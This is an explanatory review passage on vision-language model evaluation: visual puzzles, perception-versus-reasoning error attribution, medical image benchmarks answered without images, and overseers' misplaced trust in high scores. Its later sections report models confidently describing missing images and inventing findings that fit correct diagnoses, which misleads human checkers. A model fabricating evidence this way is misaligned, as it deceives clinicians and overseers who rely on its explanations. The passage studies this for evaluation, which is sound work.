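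People also do worse when they have to answer in their own words. When Wasi and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions, people's scores fell from 87.6 to 64.9 percent and GPT-5-mini's fell from 54.3 to 40.9 percent. The gap between them shrank from 33 to 24 points, so its size can depend on the form of the question even when the pictures are the same.

The choice of questions can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with unrelated errors. On a test made of the 20 questions the first model missed, it would score zero, while the second would be expected to score 80 percent. Kanade and Ganu came close to this when they set the difficulty of their tasks according to where GPT-4o began to fail. BabyVision's published procedure has no such step, and its questions come from material for children. A test that selects for failure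 can still show whether models that were not used in the selection share the weakness.

BabyVision has a less obvious bias in favour of people. Its experts discarded every question they couldn't agree on, which makes the answers trustworthy but also removes questions that people find hard. Lin's program didn't filter its pictures this way, and the adults scored only 64 to 81 percent, though they still beat both models on all three tasks.

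A different problem with Lin's comparison is that the models and the adults worked under unequal conditions. The models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 received the pictures at a low detail setting. The adults could zoom in and take as long as they liked, although they weren't allowed to make sketches. The gap therefore shows what these models miss at first sight, and they might do considerably better with reasoning and Python.

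Lin also compared models and people question by question. Of the 19 questions that at least 80 percent of the adults got right, both models missed 5 and both solved 8. Of the 22 that fewer than 70 percent of the adults got right, both models missed 16 and both solved 2. On these tasks, the questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too. The clearest cases of uneven competence are the 5 questions that were easy for people but that both models missed.

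## Visual puzzles: when a perception error is recorded as a reasoning error

Two of the BabyVision tasks that models did badly on, unfolded cubes and folded paper, also appear in intelligence tests, where a low score usually counts as evidence of weak reasoning. Researchers have often interpreted models' scores on visual puzzles the same way. The best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and models have long done much worse on them than people have, so the gap looks like a gap in reasoning.

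A model that misreads a grid will get the puzzle wrong, however well it reasons. Its score can therefore understate how well it reasons, just as a score can overstate how well a model sees if it doesn't need the image to answer.

Take an invented puzzle in which each grid is a single row of eight cells containing a black bar.

| | Bar before | Bar after |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Cells 1–2 | Cells 3–4 |
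| Second example | Cells 1–3 | Cells 4–6 |
| Test | Cells 1–4 | ? |

The bar moves right by its own length, so the answer is cells 5–8. If a model sees the last bar of the second example one cell too far left, in cells 3–5, both bars seem to have moved two cells. The model concludes that bars always move two cells and answers 3–6. Its inference is sound given what it saw, but the model scores zero, the same as one that saw every bar correctly but couldn't find the rule.

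### How VRIQ assigns the blame

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tried to tell these two failures apart. The test, first posted in February 2026, has 1,500 puzzles in five categories: completing a sequence, filling in the missing panel of a matrix, finding the odd one out, rotating a figure, and picturing a three-dimensional shape. Two-thirds of the puzzles use abstract shapes, many of them adapted from civil-service exams, and the rest use everyday pictures. The table shows average scores over the five categories. The scores for the last three models come from a later version with a somewhat different set of puzzles.

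| | Abstract | Everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.3% | 51.8% |
| People | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 70.9% | 67.0% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues take the higher scores on everyday pictures as a sign that perception is the main problem, because both kinds of puzzle belong to the same reasoning categories. But the two kinds don't really use the same rules. One everyday sequence shows a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and anyone who knows how frogs develop can complete it without working out an abstract rule.

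More direct evidence comes from short follow-up questions, called probes, about each puzzle a model failed. Perception probes each ask about one visible fact, with the picture still in view. Reasoning probes remove the picture and give the facts in words. In one matrix puzzle, the top-left panel has a large outlined arrow with a small filled square inside. The top-right panel has a large outlined square and a small filled arrow. The bottom-left panel has a large filled pentagon and a small outlined circle. A perception probe asks which small shape is in the bottom-left panel. A reasoning probe describes all three panels and asks whether the missing one would have a small outlined pentagon. It would, because the two shapes in each row swap both size and fill.

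The researchers applied this method to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Perception probes | Reasoning probe | Label | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong | Right | Perception only | 56% |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Both | 43% |
| All right | Wrong | Reasoning only | 1% |
| All right | Right | None | not reported |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models face "an almost entirely perceptual bottleneck". The results don't support so strong a conclusion, partly because a failed puzzle is blamed on perception if the model misses even one perception probe. The matrix puzzle above has six probes. A model that gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, would miss at least one on 47 percent of such puzzles (1 − 0.9⁶). The five models had failure rates ranging from 31 percent on colour to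 74 percent on counting, so they would miss a probe on nearly every puzzle, whether or not the missed fact mattered. The reported method also uses the probes only on failed puzzles. Without the same probes on solved puzzles, we can't tell whether the misses caused the failures.

The reasoning probes are also easier than the puzzles. Some can be posed as yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. According to the researchers, a probe may even include the rule, such as "each element rotates clockwise by 45°". A model that passes such a probe can apply a rule but may be unable to discover one.

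Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that most of the 43 percent of failures labeled as both perception and reasoning errors are perception errors that led to apparent reasoning errors. But the reasoning probe supplies the correct facts without the picture, so misreading the picture can't explain a wrong answer to it. A fairer summary is that about 99 percent of the failures involved perception problems and about 44 percent involved reasoning problems.

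The sample is also small: the published percentages are consistent with about 55 failures per model. For one of the Qwen models, the three labels cover only 98.2 percent of failures, which leaves one unlabelled, perhaps because the model passed every probe.

### Describing first, solving second

Another method splits the task into two stages. First, a model describes each picture in words. Then a model solves the puzzle from the descriptions. If the score rises a lot, the difficulty was probably in getting information out of the pictures.

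In the invented puzzle, the first stage should describe the last grid of the second example as "a bar in cells 4 to 6". If the solver answers 5–8 when given this and the other four descriptions, it can find the rule, so its earlier failure looks like one of perception. If it still answers 3–6, it has failed to find the rule from correct facts, so the error is one of reasoning. If the first stage instead produces "cells 3 to 5", the final answer will probably still be wrong, but the written description will show the misreading.

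*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) applied this test to three sets of ARC-style puzzles. Mini-ARC uses smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings and must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, certain objects make a board light up, and the solver must predict what other combinations of objects will do.

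To keep the describing model from solving the puzzle, the researchers had it describe each picture separately. It never saw a "before" and an "after" together, so it couldn't report what had changed. In symbols, a puzzle consists of n example pairs and a test picture,

T = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁}

and the solver receives

T′ = {(x₁, g(x₁), y₁, g(y₁)), …, (xₙ, g(xₙ), yₙ, g(yₙ)), (xₙ₊₁, g(xₙ₊₁))}

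where g(x) is the description of picture x. If the outputs are labels and not pictures, they stay as they are. By this formula, the solver keeps the pictures and gets the descriptions in addition, so the experiment measures what the words add.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
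| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains are consistent, but GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles. The effect was much larger in a further experiment, in which GPT-4o described the ACRE pictures and LLaVA-1.5 solved the puzzles. The score rose to 82.5 percent. GPT-4o scored 93 percent on its own, so better descriptions closed about 85 percent of the gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires once it had accurate descriptions of the objects.

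Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 200 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. These are the combined counts for the three tests.

| | Pictures only | With own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning errors | 17 | 34 |
| All wrong answers | 120 | 96 |

The paper attributes about 80 percent of failures to perception errors, and the counts for pictures alone give 86 percent. Perfect vision would not necessarily fix that many failures, because assigning each failure to its earliest error hides any later ones. If a model misreads a grid, the failure counts only as a perception error, even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway. When the models had descriptions, perception errors fell by 41, but reasoning errors doubled, and wrong answers fell by only 24.

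Reading a model's reasoning is also an uncertain way to find the cause of an error. To test how well people and models can do it, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, had GPT-5 plant one error in each of thousands of otherwise sound chains of reasoning about pictures, then discarded the cases where the error type was ambiguous. Given four types to choose from, including perception and reasoning, human experts identified the type correctly between 76 and 90 percent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did so 66.7 percent of the time. Real failures can contain several errors, which should make them harder to classify.

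### Models that reason better from their own captions

In the two-model ACRE experiment, a stronger model than the solver wrote the descriptions. When a model improves with its own descriptions, it must do so for a different reason, because it has received no new information about the picture from outside.

*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studied this with pictures of everyday objects placed in one of four corners. Models had to report or compare the objects' categories or positions, sometimes after blank or distracting pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in the experiment, scored 78.6 percent on memory questions about categories but only 42.2 percent on those about positions. People scored about 96 percent on both.

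The researchers then changed what the model received in three ways. In one version, they replaced the pictures with true captions to check that the model understood the questions. In another, they had the model caption each picture in a separate conversation, then gave it those captions instead of the pictures. In the third, they gave it both the pictures and its own captions. Weng and colleagues report that models that struggled with the pictures improved markedly when they reasoned over their own captions.

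The information in those captions must have passed through the model's vision encoder, so if the model fails to use it when answering from the picture, the failure happens after the encoder. The linear probes on BlindTest's lines and circles suggested the same. Weng and colleagues therefore attribute much of the trouble to combining visual information with reasoning, a step that doesn't fit neatly under either "perception" or "reasoning".

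### How much of the puzzle does a description solve?

Describing pictures one at a time prevents the most obvious leak, a caption that announces the rule. It doesn't prevent subtler help. The last grid in the second example of the invented puzzle could be described in at least two ways:

- 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0
- A bar of length 3, starting in cell 4

Both descriptions are accurate, but the second also chooses the right features, which is often the hard part of a puzzle. With the first, the solver still has to notice that the three filled cells form one object and that its length might matter. The second supplies both ideas, and the rule almost follows from the numbers, because a bar of length 2 moves from cell 1 to cell 3 and a bar of length 3 moves from cell 1 to cell 4.

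Wang and colleagues told the describing model to attend to features that people notice naturally, such as objects, colours and shapes. They argue that any gain must therefore come from better perception. That conclusion assumes that dividing a grid into objects is perception, but a critic could equally call it the first step of reasoning. Weng and colleagues' captions raise a similar problem because the instructions asked for category and location, the two properties the questions were about. Writing a description also gives a model extra steps of computation, which might help even if its perception stayed the same.

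One of the VRIQ examples shows how hard it can be to tell a perception error from a reasoning error. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and enlarge the pictures, had to continue a series of log piles. It counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs, called this the Fibonacci pattern and predicted eight, then chose the wrong pile. The first version of the paper credits o3 with finding the pattern and blames a perception error, miscounting the logs in the answer options. The later version adds that o3's own counts don't match the Fibonacci numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, so o3 also made a reasoning error that the researchers missed at first.

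Sometimes a model perceives and reasons well when each skill is tested separately but fails when it must use both. *CREATE* (2026) tests models on puzzles in which several pictures share a hidden link. For example, pictures of a bed, a bank and a mouth lead to "river". Models often failed to find the link even after naming every picture correctly, but did much better when given the same words as plain text. The best model solved 90 percent of the puzzles from text. Naming the pictures first beat the text version on only three puzzles. The paper concludes that the pictures interfere with reasoning about words the model has already produced. If so, a model can pass every perception and reasoning check and still fail the puzzle, an outcome for which VRIQ has no label.

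### When the grid arrives as text

ARC grids are easy to write as rows of numbers, and Wang and colleagues note that some systems receive them in that form. When those systems fail, misreading a picture can't be the cause. The 80 percent figure from Wang and colleagues comes from GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 working from pictures in three related tests, so it doesn't apply to ARC scores that a model earned from text.

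Presenting a puzzle as text can also make it harder. In a row-by-row list of a grid with ten columns, two cells that touch vertically are ten numbers apart, and a solver has to reconstruct shapes that would be obvious in a picture. Wang and colleagues point out that people find ARC puzzles far harder as lists of numbers. A model that fails on the text version may therefore have read every number correctly but had trouble finding the objects.

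Giving the same model the same puzzles as text and as images is still a useful test, because it doesn't require classifying individual errors. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-32B on spatial puzzles of five difficulty levels. On the easiest level, the model solved about 35 percent from text and 12 percent from images. On the next level, it solved more than 10 percent from text but almost none from images. The image scores alone would have greatly understated its reasoning on these easier puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the model failed in both formats, so better vision wouldn't have helped. *VisRes Bench* (2025), which uses realistic images, also found that models reasoned well from text descriptions but scored close to chance on most of its visual tasks.

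### Newer models fail for different reasons

The later version of VRIQ replaces the probes with a variant of the two-stage test. A model describes the puzzle and then solves it in a single response, with the picture in view throughout. GPT-5.2 judges the description's accuracy by comparing it with one that people have checked. The test uses 209 puzzles of three kinds (matrices, sequences and odd one out). The resulting counts let us compare answers that followed accurate descriptions with those that followed faulty ones.

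| Model | Accurate descriptions | Correct after accurate description | Correct after faulty description | Wrong answers with a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12% | 52% | 23% | 141 of 153 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% | 61 of 101 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% | 14 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% | 3 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 88% | 88% | 4 of 25 |

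Most of the two small models' wrong answers came with a faulty description, as the earlier studies would predict. But about five in six wrong answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came after a description that the judge accepted. These two models were also about as likely to solve a puzzle when their description was faulty as when it was accepted. The errors in the descriptions may have concerned irrelevant details, or the models may have used visual information they didn't write down. In either case, the description is a poor guide to what the model saw.

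These figures have limits. The judge disagreed with human annotators on about 7 percent of descriptions, or roughly 15 per model, while the strongest models had only about 30 faulty descriptions each. The judge also allowed small omissions, so an accepted description could lack a detail needed to solve the puzzle. The puzzles were fairly easy, and GPT-4o solved 85 percent of them. They included no rotation or three-dimensional shapes. Claude Opus 5 scored 23.8 percent, about the same as guessing, on the abstract three-dimensional puzzles in the full test.

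The comparisons between text and images still support the central claim that a low score on picture puzzles is not, by itself, evidence of weak reasoning. The claim that nearly all failures are perceptual has much less support. The evidence for it comes mainly from older or smaller models and from rules that classify a failure as perceptual whenever a perception error is present, and the claim doesn't fit the newer models' results on these 209 puzzles.

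## Medical image questions answered without the image, and how overseers misread high scores

A model may be able to answer picture questions without the pictures, so a high score alone isn't evidence of good vision. Researchers check for this by asking the same questions without the images, and they call the resulting score the image-free baseline. If the baseline is close to guessing, the questions require the image, but if it is close to the model's ordinary score, the ordinary score is weak evidence that the model can see.

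In March 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reported that Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9 percent on the college-level test MMMU without any of its images. That model is long obsolete, but questions that can be answered without the image are still common in medical tests. Many medical questions give the patient's age, symptoms and history along with the scan, and a model trained on a great deal of medical text can often infer the diagnosis from those details.

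### Medical tests without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from case questions in the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). It also identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian exam for doctors with a blank placeholder. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) left out the images without telling the models. *PathoJev* (2026) ran a similar test on two sizes of a model for pathology, the study of diseased tissue.

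| Study | Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | JAMA cases | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| | NEJM cases | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| | NEJM, image required | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| | NEJM, image required | GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | Italian exam | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| | Italian exam | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
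| | Italian exam | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Asadi and colleagues | MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| | MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| *PathoJev* | PathVQA | 9B version | 94.6% | 62.1% |
| | PathVQA | 27B version | 95.1% | 86.2% |

Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy, on average, when they lost the images from six tests. That figure needs two qualifications. The paper's own counts for three of the tests give Gemini 3 Pro only 47 to 55 percent. The ratio also gives models credit for lucky guesses. MedXpertQA has five options per question, so blind guessing would score 20 percent and "keep" 31 percent of GPT-5.1's accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate c from the score with images, A, and the score without them, A₀:

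(A₀ − c) / (A − c) = (43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) ≈ 53 percent

About half of what GPT-5.1 achieved beyond guessing on this test didn't depend on the images.

GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Test designers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some.

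A large drop is also ambiguous. Felizzi and colleagues treat GPT-4o's fall of 27.9 points as the strongest sign of visual grounding among their four models, but note that the fall was so large mainly because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o's 3.4 percent on the NEJM questions, far below the guessing rate of 20 percent, has the same cause. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it doesn't show how well a model uses an image it is given.

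Some tests do require their images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that models scored close to chance when given only the text of questions about CT and MRI scans. On the test in *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones cut the accuracy of all five models by roughly 25 percent.

### How a correct answer arises without looking

Clues in the question are the simplest route, and their strength varies with the subject. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, gave 20 models 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for eleven health professions, then repeated the questions without the images. For each model they counted the share of answers that were right only with the image (p₁₀) and the share that were right only without it (p₀₁). The net benefit of the image is

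Δ = p₁₀ − p₀₁

For six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Δ was 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The nurses' figure comes from a small set, apparently 36 questions, but Δ was also high on the pharmacists' questions, at 31.6 points. The physicians' questions often show a scan and describe the patient at length. The nurses' and pharmacists' questions mostly show charts, tables or chemical structures whose contents aren't given in the text. So an image-free baseline measured on one medical exam can't be used for another.

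Answer options can also give the answer away. GPT-5 got 37.7 percent of the 175 NEJM questions right without the picture, though many of them ask little more than what the diagnosis is. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, its score fell to 32.0 percent. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, it fell to 20.0 percent, the guessing rate. With the picture, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3 to 90.9 percent, because the wrong options had become easy to rule out. The original options must therefore have contained clues to the answer. For example, exam writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the disease that has most in common with the other four is a good guess.

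A model may also remember the question. The original options would then serve as a reminder that is lost when they are replaced, so this experiment can't separate memory from clever guessing. An older comparison points more directly to memory. Sphinx-X-MoE, a 2024 model, scored 43.6 percent on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built on. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* attributes such gains to test questions that slipped into the later training, although practice with the question format could account for part of them.

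Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a very large test about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source. But the result shows that a model can use patterns in the test to get a record score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

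Ordinary training does little to discourage such shortcuts, because it rewards the right answer however the model reaches it. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model that ignores images can come within I(A; V | Q) of the best possible training result, where I(A; V | Q) is the information the image V adds about the answer A beyond what the question Q provides. If the wording of a question makes "yes" 95 percent likely, even a perfectly clear image can add at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. A model therefore gains little in training from learning to use images when they add little to the questions.

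### Swapping the patient, erasing the lesion

A high score without images shows that a model can answer the questions without them, but the model may still use images when it has them. The 27B version of PathoJev, for example, might examine every slide it is given carefully. To test whether a model uses its images, researchers keep an image in place and change what it shows.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then swapped each X-ray for another patient's, once with the same result for the finding in question and once with the opposite result. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4 percent of its correct answers when the finding differed and 25.7 percent when it was the same, so only the 22.7-point difference reflects the finding itself.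 LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question.

A text-only control scored 55.3 percent overall, outscoring two of the systems that received the X-rays. On a subset in which every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8 percent, although always answering "Yes" would have scored 100. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73.

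Swapping patients changes the whole picture. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the part that mattered. In November 2026 they took 219 images with a polyp, tumour or other lesion, erased the lesion with software that fills the gap with plausible tissue, and asked whether a lesion was present. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

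share of erased images where the model doesn't report the lesion − share of control images where it doesn't report it

A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer, or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. The table shows three of the nine commercial models tested.

| Model | Right when the lesion is there | Lesion reported after erasure | Lesion reported in healthy, unedited images | Main measure |
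|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |

None of the nine models reported a lesion when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, so all nine would have passed a test that used only blank images. The result also shows that something in the picture, not the question alone, prompted these answers, much as models give the usual number of legs for an animal they recognise.

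A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of the erasures without knowing which images had been edited, and they still saw the finding in 16. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore have been correct readings of what the software left behind. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, a small sample, the models still reported the lesion 43 percent of the time on average, with a margin of about 12 points either way.

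### Left and right in scans

Radiologists must be able to tell left from right, because reporting a tumour in the wrong kidney is a dangerous mistake. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested four models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, on randomly rotated and flipped slices from abdominal CT scans. The researchers asked whether one organ was above, below, left or right of another. The models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

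GPT-4o's answers about left and right matched the picture 50.6 percent of the time and normal human anatomy 75.7 percent of the time. When the organs were labeled with letters and the questions used only those letters, its accuracy rose above 85 percent. The model could judge positions, but the organs' names led it to answer from memory of normal anatomy.

A more charitable reading of the 75.7 percent is that GPT-4o may have used "right" to mean the patient's right, as a radiologist would. Flipping the image doesn't change which side of the patient the liver is on. But the instructions said to answer from the image, and "above" and "below" are less open to this misunderstanding. GPT-4o still scored at chance across all four directions combined.

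Newer models are still poor at locating organs in medical images. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked models to draw a box around a named organ. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect box scores 1. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average of 0.24, while a box always placed in the image's centre scored 0.10. Yet GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.1 percent of the short-answer questions from the same collection.

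A badly placed box doesn't prove that the model failed to find the organ, because giving exact coordinates is a separate skill. When the researchers also cropped images to the correct region, GPT-5.5's accuracy on anatomy questions fell from 84.8 to 66.8 percent, so it had evidently relied on the surroundings. That is often legitimate, since nobody can tell a left kidney from a right one in a tight crop, but it can also lead a model to report a polyp that is no longer there.

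Models that don't use language can also rely on normal anatomy. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (2026) tested two organ-outlining programs on CT scans mirrored to imitate a rare condition in which a person's organs are reversed. The programs failed completely on the spleen and, in most scans, on the liver.

### Why a fluent explanation isn't evidence of looking

An overseer (anyone who decides what an AI system may do or checks what it has done) might hope to catch these failures by reading the model's explanation. A model that describes a shadow in the lower left lung and then diagnoses pneumonia seems to have used the image.

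Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images that they never supplied. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in AI testing, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. A photograph that fails to upload could therefore lead to a detailed false alarm.

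In the Italian exam, GPT-5-mini received a blank placeholder instead of a heart tracing. It described a slow heartbeat and a mismatch between the upper and lower chambers, and correctly diagnosed a complete heart block. The model invented these findings, but they fitted the diagnosis, and nothing in the wording would have warned a reader. A correct diagnosis makes invented findings harder to catch because it gives the reader no reason to check them.

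A model can describe an image in the same way whether or not it has received one, so the description alone doesn't show whether it had the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's responses to each question with and without the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a related comparison using blank and shuffled images. On one radiology test, a model trained with images made claims about visual details in 69 percent of its answers. In 48 percent of its answers, it made such claims even though changing the image didn't change the answer. The 48 percent is an upper estimate of how often the model invented evidence, because a model can process an image properly and still give an answer that the text alone would have supported.

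Stated confidence doesn't help overseers tell whether a model relied on the relevant part of an image, either. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the region radiologists had marked than in correct answers that didn't.

### From a hard test to an easy skill

Overseers who trust a model because of its test scores are usually making an inference like this one:

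1. This model passed a hard test of reading medical images.
2. People who pass that test can tell left from right in a scan and can see whether a lesion is there.
3. So this model can do those things.

Premise 1 is true of many models, and premise 2 is true of nearly all doctors. The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 concerns only people. The argument also depends on a false premise, usually unstated, that whatever holds for people who pass the test also holds for models that pass it.

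The reason becomes clear from how often candidates pass without the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidates can read scans and that 80 percent of those pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who passed has the skill is

P(skill | pass) = P(pass | skill) P(skill) / [P(pass | skill) P(skill) + P(pass | no skill) P(no skill)]

If only 2 percent of people without the skill pass, the probability that a person who passes has the skill is 0.40 / 0.41, or 98 percent. If 60 percent of models without the skill pass because the text gives away enough answers, the same probability for a model is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57 percent, so its pass is weak evidence of the skill. A high score without the images is a sign that the 60 percent case may apply.

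If a model scores low without the images, a high score with them is better evidence that it sees well, but still not proof. A test can require the image without requiring every skill that people bring to it. For example, someone who can't follow a line through a maze may still recognise a disease from its texture. This helps explain how Gemini 3 Pro could do well on MMMU and poorly on BabyVision, the test by Chen and colleagues.

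### What people expect of an AI model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this kind of inference. They collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. The questions covered 79 tasks from two standard text-based tests. People's judgements were consistent enough for software to predict. More capable models, such as GPT-4, sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially where mistakes had serious consequences.

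An invented example shows how a better model could do worse in use. Suppose there are 100 tasks that look easy and 100 that look hard. People give the old model only the easy-looking tasks because they see it fail at hard ones, but they give the new model all 200 because they see it succeed at hard ones.

| | Easy tasks right | Hard tasks right | Tasks people give it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
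| Old model | 90 | 20 | 100 easy | 90 | 10 |
| New model | 85 | 75 | All 200 | 160 | 40 |

The new model is much better overall, but it makes four times as many mistakes. If the harm from a mistake is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of a right answer, people were better off with the old model.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project to find out whether there is any level of difficulty at which users can safely stop checking. The subjects were addition, vocabulary, geography and science, according to IBM's *Large(r) language models*. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, the larger and more heavily trained models made errors, and people checking the answers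 didn't reliably catch them. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer.

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe similar failures in models released later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview. Those examples are anecdotes, and all of these models are now obsolete. The studies' lasting contribution is the point that a model's errors can become rarer as tasks get easier without ever becoming rare enough to ignore.

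The 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested what happens when people act on their expectations. They gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2 percent more, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced clearly better work. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. It required consultants to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading without details from the notes. Among consultants without AI, 84.5 percent reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with GPT-4.

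The researchers picked a task the model would fail, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work. A GPT-4 failure from 2023 is also weak evidence about current models. But many of the experienced professionals in the study accepted a wrong answer on a task they could do themselves.

### Does experience correct the overseer?

A natural reply is that people who work with a model every day will discover its weak spots and stop trusting it there, so their mistaken first impressions shouldn't matter for long.

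Explaining a model's error in its instructions sometimes helps. *MedGround* (2026) used an AI model to check descriptions of chest X-rays, but the model kept rejecting valid statements about left and right. It hadn't taken into account that X-rays show the patient's right side on the left of the picture. When the researchers explained this in the instructions, the share of descriptions that passed rose from 89 to 97 percent. The error was systematic, and the researchers knew which side was correct.

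Overseers often lack that second advantage. If a model infers the right diagnosis from the patient's history and invents the visual evidence, the overseer sees a correct answer and becomes more confident. Rare errors are hard to find even when every answer is checked. A model that is wrong 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 cases in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰). If its errors are concentrated in unusual patients, those 100 cases may not include any such patients.

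A short briefing isn't enough either. In the consultant experiment, some of the GPT-4 users were first trained to use it. About 60 percent of them got the right answer on the task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, compared with 70 percent of the GPT-4 users without training. The experiment tested only one brief session, so it doesn't show what months of practice would do. Wout Schellaert, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, is more pessimistic. He argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers.

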